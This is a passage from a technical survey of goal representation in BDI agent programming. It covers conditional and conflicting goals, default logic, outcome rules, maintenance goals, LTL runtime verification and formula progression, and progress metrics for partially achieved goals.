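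The condition ψ matters only when the interpreter creates the goal. If the robot becomes busy later, it keeps the goal until it believes that the room is clean or that it has work.

In this rule, ¬Busy is a condition on when to clean, since being idle is no reason to want a clean room. Sardina and Padgham's example therefore combines the conditions for having a goal with those for pursuing it. This does little harm here because the robot still believes the room is dirty, so the rule can create the goal again once the robot is free. The museum robot, by contrast, lost its goal because the goal depended on seeing the cup, which was out of sight by morning.

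Motivation rules test only beliefs, so they cannot make one goal depend on another. The interpreter also does not check whether a new goal conflicts with an existing one, although Sardina and Padgham suggest adding such a check.

### Conditional goals that conflict

Both gaps are the subject of a chapter in van Riemsdijk's thesis and of a later article with the same title, *Goals in Conflict* by van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Meyer (2009). The thesis introduces goal adoption rules, written

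β, κ ⇒ φ

Here β is a condition on the agent's beliefs, κ is a condition on its goals, and φ is the new goal. For example, an agent that believes it is at home and has the goal of being in New York adopts the goal of being at the airport.

Such rules can pull in opposite directions. In van Riemsdijk's example, an agent has a reason to take the bus if it is raining and a reason not to take the bus if it wants to be on time. A rule for taking a taxi completes the case:

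- B(rain) ⇒ bus
- G(onTime) ⇒ ¬bus
- G(¬bus) ⇒ taxi

Suppose the agent believes it is raining and has onTime in its goal base. If it simply applied every rule whose condition holds, it would have the goals bus and ¬bus together. Van Riemsdijk avoids this with default logic, which Raymond Reiter devised in 1980 for reasoning with rules of thumb. A default rule has the form

φ : ψ₁, …, ψₙ / χ

It means: given φ, conclude χ, provided that each of ψ₁, …, ψₙ is consistent with the final set of conclusions. Translating the agent's goals into default rules takes four steps:

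1. Discard every adoption rule whose belief condition does not hold at present.
2. In each remaining rule, make the goals it requires the prerequisite φ. If it requires the absence of a goal ψ, add ¬ψ to the consistency conditions.
3. Add the rule's own conclusion to its consistency conditions, so that the agent derives a goal only if it fits with the others.
4. Turn each sentence γ in the goal base into the rule ⊤ : γ / γ. The symbol ⊤ stands for a sentence that is always true, so a stored goal has no real prerequisite.

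For the agent in the rain, this produces four default rules:

- ⊤ : onTime / onTime
- ⊤ : bus / bus
- onTime : ¬bus / ¬bus
- ¬bus : taxi / taxi

The possible sets of goals are the extensions of these rules. To test whether a set E is an extension, we build a second set, starting from the empty set. We repeatedly add its logical consequences and the conclusion of every rule whose prerequisite follows from it and whose consistency conditions do not contradict E. E is an extension if the second set ends up equal to E.

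Take the candidate with onTime and bus. Both enter at once, because their rules have no real prerequisite. The rule for ¬bus cannot apply, since ¬bus contradicts the candidate, and without ¬bus the taxi rule has no prerequisite. The procedure therefore reproduces the candidate. If the candidate contains ¬bus instead, the bus rule cannot apply, and the procedure adds onTime, then ¬bus, then taxi. There are exactly two extensions, each of which also includes its logical consequences:

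- E₁ = {onTime, bus}
- E₂ = {onTime, ¬bus, taxi}

Gφ is true relative to an extension if φ follows from that extension. Goals within one extension combine, as they do in the chosen-worlds logics, so relative to E₂ the agent has the goal of both being on time and taking a taxi. Goals from different extensions do not combine, as with conflicting goals in GOAL.

A credulous agent accepts whatever follows from at least one extension. In the rain, it accepts onTime, bus, ¬bus and taxi as goals, though not all at once. A sceptical agent accepts only what follows from every extension, so it accepts onTime but neither bus nor taxi. It also accepts "bus or taxi", which follows from both extensions, but it can act on that only if it has a plan for such an open-ended goal.

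Van Riemsdijk chooses the credulous reading for forming intentions, because an agent may try to reach any of its goals as long as it does not pursue conflicting ones together. But the agent must not combine goals from different extensions. Suppose a thirsty agent wants coffee if it does not want tea, and tea if it does not want coffee. A third rule gives it the goal of finding a tray if it wants both. The extensions are {coffee} and {tea}. If G meant "in some extension", G(tea) and G(coffee) would both be true. The condition of the tray rule would then be satisfied, though the tray is in neither extension.

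Van Riemsdijk therefore evaluates all goal formulas relative to a single extension E, and proves that the rules then work as intended: if a rule's conditions hold relative to E and its conclusion is consistent with E, the conclusion is a goal relative to E.

The tea drinker example also shows a flaw in an earlier version of the theory. The agent forms the intention to get coffee, but it is still thirsty, and {tea} is still an extension. Tea does not logically contradict coffee, so the agent also intends to get tea and ends up with two drinks. Van Riemsdijk fixes this by treating the goals of existing intentions as facts when computing the extensions. Once the agent intends to get coffee, coffee is in every extension, and the rule for tea no longer applies.

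**How long a conditional goal lasts.** If the rain stops, the first adoption rule no longer applies and only E₂ remains. The agent loses the goal of taking the bus, although it has neither taken the bus nor decided against it. In CANPLAN2, by contrast, a goal persists after the condition that created it stops holding. Van Riemsdijk grants that it may be undesirable for goals to come and go like this, and suggests making the agent's intentions persistent instead.

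When one goal depends on another, the rules also allow an agent to form an intention to pursue one without the other. One of van Riemsdijk's agents carries cargo and has the goal of reaching a waypoint only because it has the goal of reaching a target beyond it. The agent can form an intention to go to the waypoint without ever forming one to go on to the target, which would make the trip pointless. Conversely, a customer who wants an item in a shop should also want to pay for it, but can form an intention to get the item and none to pay. Van Riemsdijk leaves both cases to future research.

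### Ordered lists of outcomes

In *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015) object to theories that fix an agent's desires and intentions separately and only afterwards check whether they fit together. In their system, the programmer writes one kind of rule for what the agent wants, and the logic derives desires, goals and intentions from these rules.

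In their main example, Alice is deciding what to do on Saturday afternoon. She would most like to visit John. Failing that, she would visit her parents, who live near him, and if that is impossible too, she would watch a film at home. An outcome rule represents this as

saturday ⇒ visitJohn ⊙ visitParents ⊙ watchFilm

The symbol ⊙ separates the acceptable outcomes, which are listed from best to least good. The program also contains facts, rules about Alice's beliefs, rules about her obligations, and a ranking that determines which rule prevails when two have opposite conclusions. All these rules are defeasible, which means contrary evidence can override them.

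The logic derives four attitudes from an outcome rule:

- A *desire* is any item in the list, unless a stronger rule supports the opposite.
- A *goal* is the most preferred item that the agent can uphold against rules for the opposite.
- An *intention* is the first such item that does not conflict with the agent's beliefs.
- A *social intention* is the first such item that conflicts with neither its beliefs nor its obligations.

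This derivation adapts one of their abstract examples to Alice. It is Saturday, Alice believes she will not visit John because he is away, and a quarantine forbids her to visit her parents. The facts are therefore saturday, ¬visitJohn and O(¬visitParents), where O means "it is obligatory that".

1. The outcome rule applies because saturday is a fact. No rule supports the opposite of any item, so all three items are desires.
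2. The first item, visitJohn, is a goal, since no other outcome rule opposes it. The search for a goal stops there.
3. For intentions, beliefs take priority. The fact ¬visitJohn rules out the first item, so the logic moves on to visitParents. No belief conflicts with it, and it becomes an intention.
4. For social intentions, obligations take priority too. Alice's beliefs rule out visitJohn and the quarantine rules out visitParents, which leaves watchFilm.

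| | Visit John | Visit parents | Watch a film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire | yes | yes | yes |
| Goal | yes | no | no |
| Intention | no | yes | no |
| Social intention | no | no | yes |

Suppose Alice is also tired, and there is a second rule, tired ⇒ watchFilm, whose list contains only the film. The film is then the best outcome on one of her lists. Since nothing conflicts with it, it is a desire, a goal, an intention and a social intention.

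Governatori and colleagues use "goal" in an unusual sense, for what an agent would choose based on its preferences alone, before it considers what is possible or permitted. Alice therefore has the goal of visiting John although she believes she won't, and she intends to visit her parents although that is not one of her goals. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, and in van Riemsdijk's repaired theory, whatever an agent intends is also among its goals.

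**Why undecided conflicts produce no goal.** The case of the bus looks different in this logic. Let the facts be rain and G(onTime), and let the outcome rules be the same as before:

- r: rain ⇒ bus
- s: G(onTime) ⇒ ¬bus
- t: G(¬bus) ⇒ taxi

If the programmer does not rank r and s, both bus and ¬bus are desires, but neither is a goal. Without G(¬bus), rule t does not apply, so the agent does not want a taxi. If the programmer ranks s above r, ¬bus becomes a goal and so does taxi, while bus is no longer a desire.

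Governatori and colleagues favour this sceptical reading because a goal is what the agent prefers, and it would be irrational to prefer both an outcome and its opposite. An agent that cannot decide between them has no preference yet. Opposite desires are acceptable because a desire need not be compatible with anything else the agent wants.

The disagreement with van Riemsdijk is therefore partly about terminology. Van Riemsdijk concedes that goals which may conflict could equally be called desires, and keeps "goal" because agent programmers use it. The two accounts differ in practice when no one has ranked the rules. Van Riemsdijk's agent can then pick either extension and leave the house, though it has no reason within the theory to prefer one. The agent of Governatori and colleagues has no goal about transport until someone ranks the rules.

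**Side effects.** Belief rules can extend an attitude to its expected consequences. Alice usually brings John a box of chocolates, so a belief rule leads from visitJohn to chocolates. If the programmer allows desires to spread through belief rules, Alice's desire to visit John gives her the desire to bring chocolates. Allowing the same for intentions means that the dentist's patient also intends the pain. Governatori and colleagues accept this, arguing that someone who knows the pain is necessary intends to suffer it. They rely on rankings and on conflicts with beliefs and obligations to stop other side effects from becoming intentions. This restriction is much weaker than the one Khaitovich and Özgün want, since a side effect that nothing opposes still becomes an intention.

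Governatori and colleagues prove that an algorithm can compute all the conclusions of a program in time proportional to the program's size. They measure size as the number of rules plus the number of occurrences of basic sentences and their negations. After each conclusion, the algorithm simplifies the program by deleting premises it has established, discarding rules that can no longer apply, and cutting lists short. They contrast this with most rival frameworks, which typically need exponential time. Van Riemsdijk does not examine the complexity of the default-logic theory.

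Part of this efficiency comes from a simple language. The rules can only conclude basic sentences and their negations, so the language cannot express the sceptical agent's goal "bus or taxi". It also has no variables, so a rule about every room in a museum has to become a separate rule for each room, and the running time grows with the expanded program. Governatori and colleagues acknowledge a different drawback, that it is hard to translate an ordinary description of a situation into such rules.

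### Having a goal without pursuing it

Alice's beliefs affect which item on her list she commits to, but the rules have no separate way to keep a goal for later. Braubach and colleagues provide this in Jadex with two kinds of condition. When a goal's creation condition becomes true, Jadex creates a new goal and the agent adopts it. The context condition determines whether the agent may pursue a goal it already has. While the context condition is false, Jadex keeps the goal suspended. When it becomes true again, the goal becomes an option, which the agent can activate when it has nothing more important to do.

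The museum robot always has the goals of patrolling and looking for waste, so neither needs a creation condition. The context condition for patrolling is that it is night and the robot is not charging, while looking for waste requires daytime. The robot switches between the two at dawn and dusk without gaining or losing a goal.

The goal of removing a particular piece of waste needs both kinds of condition:

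- creation condition: the robot knows of some waste and is not already cleaning;
- context condition: it is daytime and the robot is not charging.

With these conditions, the robot can handle the paper cup. Seeing the cup creates the goal, nightfall suspends it, and the robot can resume it in the morning.

However, whether the robot is already cleaning has no bearing on whether it should have the goal of removing a second cup. Braubach and colleagues put "not already cleaning" in the creation condition because Jadex did not yet have a mechanism for choosing among several cleaning goals, and the condition ensured that there was only ever one. Like ¬Busy in CANPLAN2, this works because the robot stores the other pieces of waste as beliefs. But removing them is not yet one of its goals, so the robot cannot weigh it against its other goals until it has finished with the first piece.

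### Conditions on plans and reactions

An AgentSpeak agent chooses among its plans for an event by their context conditions. The museum robot could have two plans for the same event:

- remove : BinKnown ← pickUp ; goToBin ; drop
- remove : BinUnknown ← !findBin ; !remove

The robot's goal is to get rid of the cup in either case, and the plans' context conditions only determine how it does so. These conditions also apply only when a plan starts, so a plan with a daytime condition will continue even if night falls while the robot is on its way to the bin. A context condition on a plan therefore cannot replace one on a goal, which Jadex checks for as long as the goal exists.

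An AgentSpeak plan can respond to a change in the agent's beliefs as well as to a new goal. For example, a programmer might write a plan for making tea with "thirsty" as its triggering event. Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2026), in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, criticise this practice because it puts a reason for wanting tea into the recipe for making it. If the agent should also make tea when a guest arrives, it needs another copy of the recipe. The running plan also has no explicit goal, so only the programmer knows what it is for.

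Bordini and colleagues' proposal, first published as a short abstract in 2020, requires every plan to have a goal as its trigger. Reactions to changes in belief become reactive rules inside these plans. When a belief changes, the interpreter searches each of the agent's current intentions for a matching reactive rule whose condition holds, and runs that rule before the remaining steps of the plan. If two intentions contain such a rule, each runs its own rule separately, and if none does, the agent ignores the change. A robot that should always react to a low battery must therefore have a standing goal of keeping its battery charged. Bordini and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because that goal was already the real reason for the reaction.

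They tested the idea on the Contract Net Protocol, in which one agent, the initiator, announces a task, collects proposals and refusals from other agents, and awards the contract. They extended Jason and ASTRA, two platforms based on AgentSpeak. In the new Jason program, the plan for the goal of collecting bids contains the rules for handling replies. The initiator pursues this goal until all participants have answered or four seconds have passed.

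In ordinary Jason, the plans for handling replies are always in the library. If replies arrive while the agent is still sending out announcements, it therefore considers these plans before they can apply. Several replies can also trigger the plan to award the contract more than once, so the agent has to search its current intentions to check whether it is already awarding the contract. This search takes longer the more intentions the agent has.

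With one initiator and eleven participants, the running time of the new Jason grew linearly with the number of protocols running at once, and it was faster than ordinary Jason. The extended ASTRA was also faster than the original, although the two ASTRA programs were almost identical. Bordini and colleagues warn that the speed gain in Jason may be specific to this application, and they care more about tying each reaction to a goal.

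Putting a plan inside another also makes the inner plan harder to change. The interpreter searches the current intention before the rest of the library, so an inner plan always takes precedence over an outside plan for the same goal. In an ASTRA program for working through a list of tasks, Bordini and colleagues therefore leave the plan for a single task outside, so that other programs can replace it with their own.

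## When is a goal achieved?

When the museum robot drops the paper cup into a bin, it has achieved its goal of removing the cup and can discard that goal. It can never discard its goal of keeping the battery charged in this way, because even if the battery is full tonight, the robot will need charge tomorrow.

### What achievement means for each kind of goal

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues classify the four kinds of goal whose formulas appeared earlier by whether they concern an action, a single state or many states.

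| Goal | What it concerns | Formula | When the agent has achieved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| achieve φ | a single state | ◇φ | once φ holds |
| query φ | a single state | ◇(Bφ ∨ B¬φ) | once the agent believes φ or believes ¬φ |
| maintain φ | many states | □φ | at no particular moment, since φ must hold throughout |
| perform a | an action | ◇done(a) | once the agent has carried out a |

The formula ◇φ describes a path, so it can remain true after φ has become false. If the thirsty agent drinks at noon and is thirsty again by six, it has still achieved the goal it had that morning, and it needs a new goal for the evening. Other formalisms test the present state instead. *A Formal Framework for Declarative Agentic AI in Business Process Analysis* (Azarijafari, Mich and Missikoff, 2026) defines a goal by the business records that must exist. Some of its goals require exactly one of two alternatives,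 so a pizza shop could have the goal that each order is recorded as either valid or invalid. If a clerk then files the same order under both headings, the goal no longer counts as achieved.

A perform goal is usually just a name that selects plans from the library, such as "do the night round". Van Riemsdijk and colleagues count it as achieved when one of those plans has run to the end without an error. Under an earlier proposal, it counted as achieved as soon as the agent had selected a plan, so a robot's round could count as achieved before the robot left the charging station. Under the stricter rule, one completed round oddly removes both copies of a perform goal that the robot has adopted twice, unless the programmer gives each copy its own identifier.

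Designers often give a maintenance goal an end point. The formula φ U τ, for example, requires φ only until τ holds. Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022), in *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents*, write maintain(k, m, S, F) for a goal that starts when the context k holds and keeps m true until the agent believes S or F. A Mars rover might use such a goal to keep enough charge to return to its base, with "the rover is at its base" as S. Harland et al. call S the success condition but point out that its truth means only that the goal has served its purpose. The rover may still have let its charge fall too low several times on the way, recovering each time.

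### Maintenance with repairs

The formula □φ does not allow such recoveries, because once φ lapses, the formula stays false even if φ is later restored. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues therefore describe a reactive maintenance goal, in which the agent waits until φ is false and then acts to restore it. Their formula is □(¬φ → ◇φ), which means that whenever φ is false, it will eventually be true again.

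This formula is equivalent to the shorter □◇φ, "always eventually φ". On a path that satisfies the longer formula, ◇φ holds wherever φ holds, because "eventually" includes the present, and the formula requires ◇φ wherever φ is false. So ◇φ holds at every point, which is what □◇φ means. Conversely, if ◇φ holds at every point, it holds at the points where φ is false, so the longer formula holds too.

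The shorter form, □◇φ, makes it clear that the goal sets no deadline. A robot satisfies □◇charged even if its battery is flat for a year, charged for a minute, flat for two years, charged for a minute, and so on for ever. A designer who wants φ restored promptly has to include a time limit in the formula. For example, □(¬φ → (Xφ ∨ XXφ)), where X means "in the next state", is true if φ is never false for more than two states in a row.

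Adding an end point does not produce a deadline either. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues write the goal of repairing φ until ψ holds as (□(¬φ → ◇φ)) U ψ. The part before U requires φ to keep coming back forever, and if this is true at one point on a path, it is true at every point. So unless ψ holds at the start, the formula requires φ to keep coming back even after ψ first holds, but doesn't require any repair before then.

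Their program for reactive maintenance comes closer to what a designer would want. It activates the goal when the agent believes φ is false, and suspends it only when the repair plan has finished and the agent believes φ. The goal never leaves the goal base, so it can be reactivated the next time the agent believes φ is false.

### What a finite run can settle

Formulas with ◇ and □ describe infinite paths, but anyone watching an agent has seen only a finite part of one. Software engineers face the same problem in runtime verification, where a program called a monitor watches another program run and checks it against a formula. The formulas usually belong to linear temporal logic (LTL), the logic of ◇, □, U and X on single paths. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define three verdicts that a monitor can give after a finite run u:

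- *true*, if every infinite continuation of u satisfies the formula;
- *false*, if no infinite continuation of u satisfies it;
- *inconclusive*, in all other cases.

Once the verdict is true or false, later events cannot change it, so the monitor can stop. The possible verdicts depend on the formula. In this table, φ and ψ are conditions without temporal operators.

| Formula | Can a finite run confirm it? | Can a finite run refute it? |
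|---|---|---|
| ◇φ | yes, as soon as φ holds | no |
| □φ | no | yes, as soon as φ is false |
| φ U ψ | yes, if ψ arrives while φ has held so far | yes, if φ is false before ψ arrives |
| □◇φ | no | no |

An agent can therefore observe that it has achieved an achievement goal, but not that it never will. Even after a hundred days without soda, there may be soda the next day. With a maintenance goal, the agent can observe that it has failed, but a hundred days of success don't guarantee another. A monitor may find that the formula "φ until ψ" is satisfied or violated, or it may never reach a verdict. If φ always holds and ψ never does, the path violates the formula, but the monitor never detects the violation.

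A monitor can never reach a verdict on □◇φ, because after any finite run φ could still recur forever or never hold again. Bauer and colleagues call a finite run an ugly prefix if no continuation of it can lead to a verdict of true or false. For □◇φ, even the empty run is ugly. Such formulas are common in practice. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 formulas from a public collection of specifications, and 43 of these monitors could only return "inconclusive".

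The monitor reaches these verdicts without using any knowledge of how the world works. It considers every continuation that one could write down, including those in which a bankrupt factory delivers soda. An agent that can rule out such continuations may conclude that a goal cannot be achieved while the monitor's verdict is still inconclusive.

### Keeping track by rewriting the goal

One way to follow a temporal goal is to rewrite it after each state, so that the new formula describes what the rest of the path must still satisfy. This technique is called formula progression, and Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza used it in automated planning in the 1990s. Let prog(φ, s) be the formula that remains of φ after state s. The main rules are:

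- prog(p, s) is true if p holds in s and false if it doesn't, where p has no temporal operators.
- prog(◇φ, s) = prog(φ, s) ∨ ◇φ
- prog(□φ, s) = prog(φ, s) ∧ □φ
- prog(φ U ψ, s) = prog(ψ, s) ∨ (prog(φ, s) ∧ (φ U ψ))

Progressing a formula built with "not", "and" or "or" means progressing its parts. A path that starts with s satisfies φ exactly when the rest of the path satisfies prog(φ, s).

*Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming* (Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff, 2011) describes a personal assistant agent that must not book travel until the budget is approved. Its goal is ¬book U approved. This formula is true on a given day if the budget is approved, or if the agent has not booked and the formula is true from the next day. If Monday passes with neither approval nor a booking, the agent has the same goal on Tuesday. If approval then arrives on Tuesday, the formula becomes true. If the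 agent instead books on Tuesday without approval, neither condition is met and the formula becomes false.

In this example, progression reaches "true" and "false" exactly when the monitor would. It can be slower when a formula is more complicated than it needs to be. One of Bauer and colleagues' examples is □(p ∨ ◇false), which is equivalent to □p because ◇false can never be true. Once p has been false, no continuation can satisfy the formula. But progression keeps ◇false as part of the remaining goal, and progressing ◇false only gives ◇false again. Unless the program has some other way to recognise that ◇false can never be true, it will wait for ever.

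Bauer and colleagues avoid this with two automata, machines that read a path one state at a time. One accepts the paths that satisfy the formula, and the other accepts those that violate it. In each automaton, they mark the positions from which some path to acceptance remains. The verdict is false if the run so far leads to no marked position in the first automaton, and true if it leads to none in the second. In the worst case, the finished monitor's size is doubly exponential in the formula's length. But for the 54 formulas in the collection that a monitor could decide at all, the monitor had roughly as many states as the formula had symbols.

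### From temporal formulas to executable goals

An agent has to pursue a goal, whereas a monitor only reports on it. Dastani and colleagues wanted programmers to be able to use richer temporal goals without building a new planner. Their agents keep two goal bases, one for temporal formulas and one for basic goals that existing agent languages can handle. A(φ) is the basic goal of achieving φ, and M(φ, τ) is the basic goal of keeping φ true until τ. M(φ, ⊥) never ends, since ⊥ is a sentence that is never true. Rules attached to each temporal formula add the right basic goals at the right time.

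| Temporal goal | What the agent adopts |
|---|---|
| ◇φ | A(φ), unless it already believes φ |
| □φ | A(φ) if it doesn't yet believe φ, then M(φ, ⊥) |
| φ U τ | A(φ) if it doesn't yet believe φ, then M(φ, τ) |
| ◇(τ ∧ □φ) | A(φ ∧ τ) if needed, then M(φ, ⊥) |
| ◇(τ ∧ (φ U τ′)) | A(φ ∧ τ) if needed, then M(φ, τ′) |
| □(τ → (φ U τ′)) | M(φ, τ′) each time it believes φ ∧ τ |

The personal assistant also has to arrange a meeting and keep the participants available until it takes place. This goal is ◇(scheduled ∧ (available U meeting)), which has the fifth form in the table. The agent first adopts the goal of achieving a state where the meeting is in the diary and everyone is available. When it believes it has reached one, it drops the temporal formula and adopts M(available, meeting).

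Dastani and colleagues prove that active goals of these six types lead to paths that satisfy their formulas, given suitable starting conditions. For example, □φ requires the agent to believe φ when the goal becomes active. The proofs also assume that A and M always work, so that every active A(φ) ends with the agent believing φ, and φ never lapses before τ under M(φ, τ). They therefore show that the translation is correct, but not that the agent will manage to hold its meeting.

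The assumption about M matters because participants' availability can change. Dastani and colleagues introduce the example by saying that the agent should negotiate a new time if a key participant drops out. But under their rules, the temporal formula is gone by then. If M(available, meeting) lapses after all, the rules only suspend it until everyone is available again, and none of them starts a negotiation.

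Progression would keep the original goal. After a state in which the meeting is in the diary and everyone is available, it leaves

(available U meeting) ∨ ◇(scheduled ∧ (available U meeting)).

If a participant then drops out, the first half becomes false and the second half remains, so the agent still has the goal of arranging a meeting. *A unified interaction-aware goal framework*, an earlier sketch of the framework by Winikoff, Dastani and van Riemsdijk, includes a function that returns what is left of a temporal goal. But the function can return only the whole formula or nothing, so it cannot represent a goal that is half done.

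### Why finishing a plan is not enough

A perform goal is achieved when the agent has run its plan to the end. For an achievement goal, the plan is only a means, so finishing it doesn't guarantee success. The cat in the first section reached the table as planned, but the food was gone. If the cat goes by way of the shelf and finds food there, it has achieved its goal before finishing the plan, and it should eat.

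The construct Goal(s, P, f) makes an agent behave sensibly in both cases. Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues, in *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, give its meaning in transition rules. The first two, slightly simplified, deal with success and failure:

```
             B ⊨ s                                B ⊨ f
  -----------------------------        ------------------------------
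  ⟨B, Goal(s, P, f)⟩ → ⟨B, nil⟩        ⟨B, Goal(s, P, f)⟩ → ⟨B, fail⟩
```

The goal ends as soon as s or f holds, even if part of P remains. These rules take priority over the steps of the plan, so the interpreter checks s and f before each step. If s already holds when the agent adopts the goal, the goal succeeds without the agent doing anything.

A third rule deals with a plan that has ended while s and f are both still unproved. Let P′ be what remains of the plan, and let the subscript P record the original:

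```
     B ⊭ s      B ⊭ f      P′ is nil or fail
  ----------------------------------------------
  ⟨B, Goal_P(s, P′, f)⟩ → ⟨B, Goal_P(s, P, f)⟩
```

The agent restarts P whether P ended normally (nil) or failed (fail). P can contain several alternative plans, so the agent may take different steps on the next attempt.

For the cat, s is "there is food where I am" and f is "there is no food anywhere". When it reaches the empty table, s does not follow from its beliefs, so it has not succeeded. If it believes there is food somewhere else, it surveys the room and makes a new plan. If it believes there is no food left, the goal fails.

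Winikoff and colleagues prove that an agent stops pursuing such a goal if and only if s or f becomes true. This makes the agent persistent, but a careless choice of f can keep it pursuing the goal for ever. If a programmer sets the failure condition to "false", for example, the agent stops only if s becomes true.

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues also define a variant that tests s and f only between plans, so that the agent always finishes a plan it has started. This could suit a robot that should put its tools away even if the repair is complete halfway through the plan. But if s becomes true during the plan and is false again by the end, the program doesn't detect the change and starts again, even though the path satisfies ◇s and the goal is therefore achieved according to the formula.

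### True or only believed

All these rules test the agent's belief base, B, rather than the world. Winikoff and colleagues assume that the two agree, so a condition holds in the world exactly when it follows from B. Harland and colleagues assume only that beliefs are generally true. When beliefs and world differ, an agent can count a goal as achieved when it is not, or fail to recognise that it has been achieved.

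An agent may believe s when s is false. Suppose a thirsty agent has the goal of having a can of soda and picks up an empty can that it believes is full. The goal is then dropped as achieved. If the agent notices the mistake a minute later, Goal(s, P, f) is no longer in the program, and the agent resumes only if something creates the goal again. GOAL has the same weakness, because its agents cannot have as a goal anything they already believe to be true.

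The opposite mistake is failing to believe s when s is true. The agent then keeps working on a goal it has already achieved. Often this only wastes effort, but sometimes it undoes the result. If a lamp is on and the agent believes it is off, pressing the switch will turn it off.

How a program treats missing information affects which mistake is more likely. Dastani and colleagues store only positive facts in the belief base and treat anything absent from it as false when they compare an agent's beliefs with a temporal formula. An agent that has never looked into a room is therefore taken to believe that the room is not dirty, and so to have achieved the goal of a clean room. If the program instead requires positive evidence that the room is clean, the agent has to look, and it may clean a room that was already clean.

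Their proofs are also about beliefs, because the path that satisfies the temporal formula is the sequence of the agent's belief states. If an agent's sensors report "available" until the meeting starts, the agent satisfies its goal in this sense even if two of the participants are on holiday.

Query goals are a special case because their condition is about the agent's beliefs. The formula ◇(Bφ ∨ B¬φ) requires only that the agent eventually form a belief about whether φ is true. An agent that asks whether the shop is open and believes a wrong answer has achieved this goal. The formula ◇((φ ∧ Bφ) ∨ (¬φ ∧ B¬φ)) requires a correct belief, but the agent could not tell from its own beliefs whether it had met this stronger condition.

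### Trying, succeeding and being lucky

Even if the agent's beliefs are correct and the condition holds, it may sound odd to say that the agent succeeded. Hobbs and Gordon describe a student who studies for a final exam to pass a course. The student gets a zero on the exam but passes the course anyway, because the professor gives everyone an A as a political protest.

By their definition, given earlier, the student was trying to pass, since having studying as a subgoal of passing caused the studying. Success needs a further causal link. In slightly simplified notation,

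succeed(a, e1) ↔ ∃e2, e3 [try′(e2, a, e1) ∧ instanceOf(e3, e1) ∧ cause(e2, e3) ∧ Rexist(e3)]

Here e1 is the kind of event the agent a wants, e2 is the attempt, and e3 is a particular event of the wanted kind. Rexist(e3) means that e3 really happens. So an agent succeeds if its attempt causes the thing it wanted. Failure is defined by

fail(a, e1) ↔ try(a, e1) ∧ ¬∃e3 [instanceOf(e3, e1) ∧ Rexist(e3)]

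An agent fails if it tries and nothing of the kind it wanted happens. A student who studies and passes has not failed, but if the studying didn't cause the pass, the student has not succeeded either. Hobbs and Gordon say that such an agent "has lucked out". Someone who gets what they want without trying has also neither succeeded nor failed.

The definition of success is only as clear as the notion of cause, which Hobbs and Gordon chose not to define. They give axioms for it instead. Under one of these, if one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the first usually causes the third. If the professor in the story instead sees the student studying at three in the morning and awards a pass out of pity, then studying caused the pity and the pity caused the pass. By the usual rule the student succeeded, although many people would call it luck. The axiom allows exceptions, but there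 is no way to tell from the definition whether this is one.

Failure raises the problem of finite runs again. The definition mentions no time, so an agent that is still trying has failed only if the wanted event never happens, which no one can establish by observation alone. In ordinary speech, people avoid this problem by setting deadlines, so the student fails if they haven't passed by the end of term. Hobbs and Gordon's theory of time can express goals with deadlines, but the definition of failure doesn't include one.

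In CAN, a goal succeeds if s follows from the agent's beliefs, even if the agent was just lucky. The cat that finds food on the shelf succeeds whether the food was there all along or a visitor has just put it down. This is the right test for deciding whether to stop, because a cat with food in front of it has no reason to keep looking, but it is a poor test for deciding which plan to use next time, because the plan may not have caused the success. For example, a student might conclude from the A that the revision method works when the grade actually depended on the professor.

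### Partly achieved goals

So far a goal has been either achieved or not, but an agent with time for only one of two unfinished tasks may want to know which is closer to completion. Zhou, van der Torre and Zhang treat partial achievement without numbers, using a logical relation of partial implication between what the agent brings about and what it wants. On this kind of account, having bread partly achieves the goal of having bread and milk. In *Towards reasoning with partial goal satisfaction in intelligent agents*, van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith (2012) also allow quantities. Each goal has a progress metric, a function that measures how far the agent has got, and a minimum value at which the agent counts the goal as completely satisfied. In their example, agents rescuing civilians from a dangerous area may have cleared none, some or all of it.

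The framework does not specify how to calculate the metric. Harland and colleagues, building on earlier work by Thangarajah and others, propose two methods and apply them to a Mars rover that has to examine a rock, drive to a canyon and survey it.

The first method measures effort. For each resource, it divides the amount used so far by the amount used plus the amount still needed, and then averages the results. When the rover has examined the rock, it has used 1 drill bit, 40 units of memory and 150 seconds. If it completes its mission in the cheapest way, it will need no more drill bits, another 120 units of memory and another 480 seconds. This gives

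(1/1 + 40/160 + 150/630) ÷ 3 = 49.6%

If the rover has to use whichever known plans take the most effort, the figure is only 28.6 per cent, because the same effort is then a smaller share of the total.

Harland and colleagues warn that an agent can use up a lot of resources and make little progress. Their first estimate has another weakness. If the rover examined the rock without drilling, but used the same memory and time, the estimate would be 16.3 per cent instead of 49.6, although the rover would have examined the same rock and have the same journey ahead of it. The difference arises because the single drill bit counted as a resource that was 100 per cent used, which contributed two thirds of the original figure.

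The second method measures results, so it is closer to what the earlier definitions mean by achievement. It looks at each effect e in the goal's success condition and asks how far e has moved from its starting value towards its target:

completeness = Σ wₑ · (nowₑ − startₑ) / (targetₑ − startₑ) ÷ Σ wₑ

The weight wₑ expresses how important the effect is, and is 1 unless the designer changes it. The goal of surveying the canyon has two effects: the rover has a list of targets, and it has measured a target. Both start at 0 and should reach 1. When the rover has made the list but not yet begun to measure, its survey is

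((1 − 0)/(1 − 0) + (0 − 0)/(1 − 0)) ÷ 2 = 50%

complete. Effects can also have values in between. If the rover has finished 80 per cent of the measurement, the survey is (1 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 90 per cent complete. If the designer gives the measurement three times the weight of the list, the rover with only a list is 25 per cent of the way there.

The percentage depends on how the designer has divided the goal into effects, and the division may change during the mission. In a more realistic version of the survey, the rover has to measure every target on its list, and nobody knows how long the list will be until the rover has made it. A long list would make the survey less complete than it had seemed. The designer also has to choose the minimum with the effects in mind, because with equal weights and a minimum of 50 per cent, the rover could count its survey as achieved without having measured anything.

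## When is a goal achievable?

A half-finished survey is worth continuing only if the rover can still finish it. But "can" has several meanings, and an agent may be able to reach a goal in one sense and not in another. For an agent that wants to open a safe, "achievable" could mean any of the following:

- Consistency: "the safe is open" is not a contradiction.
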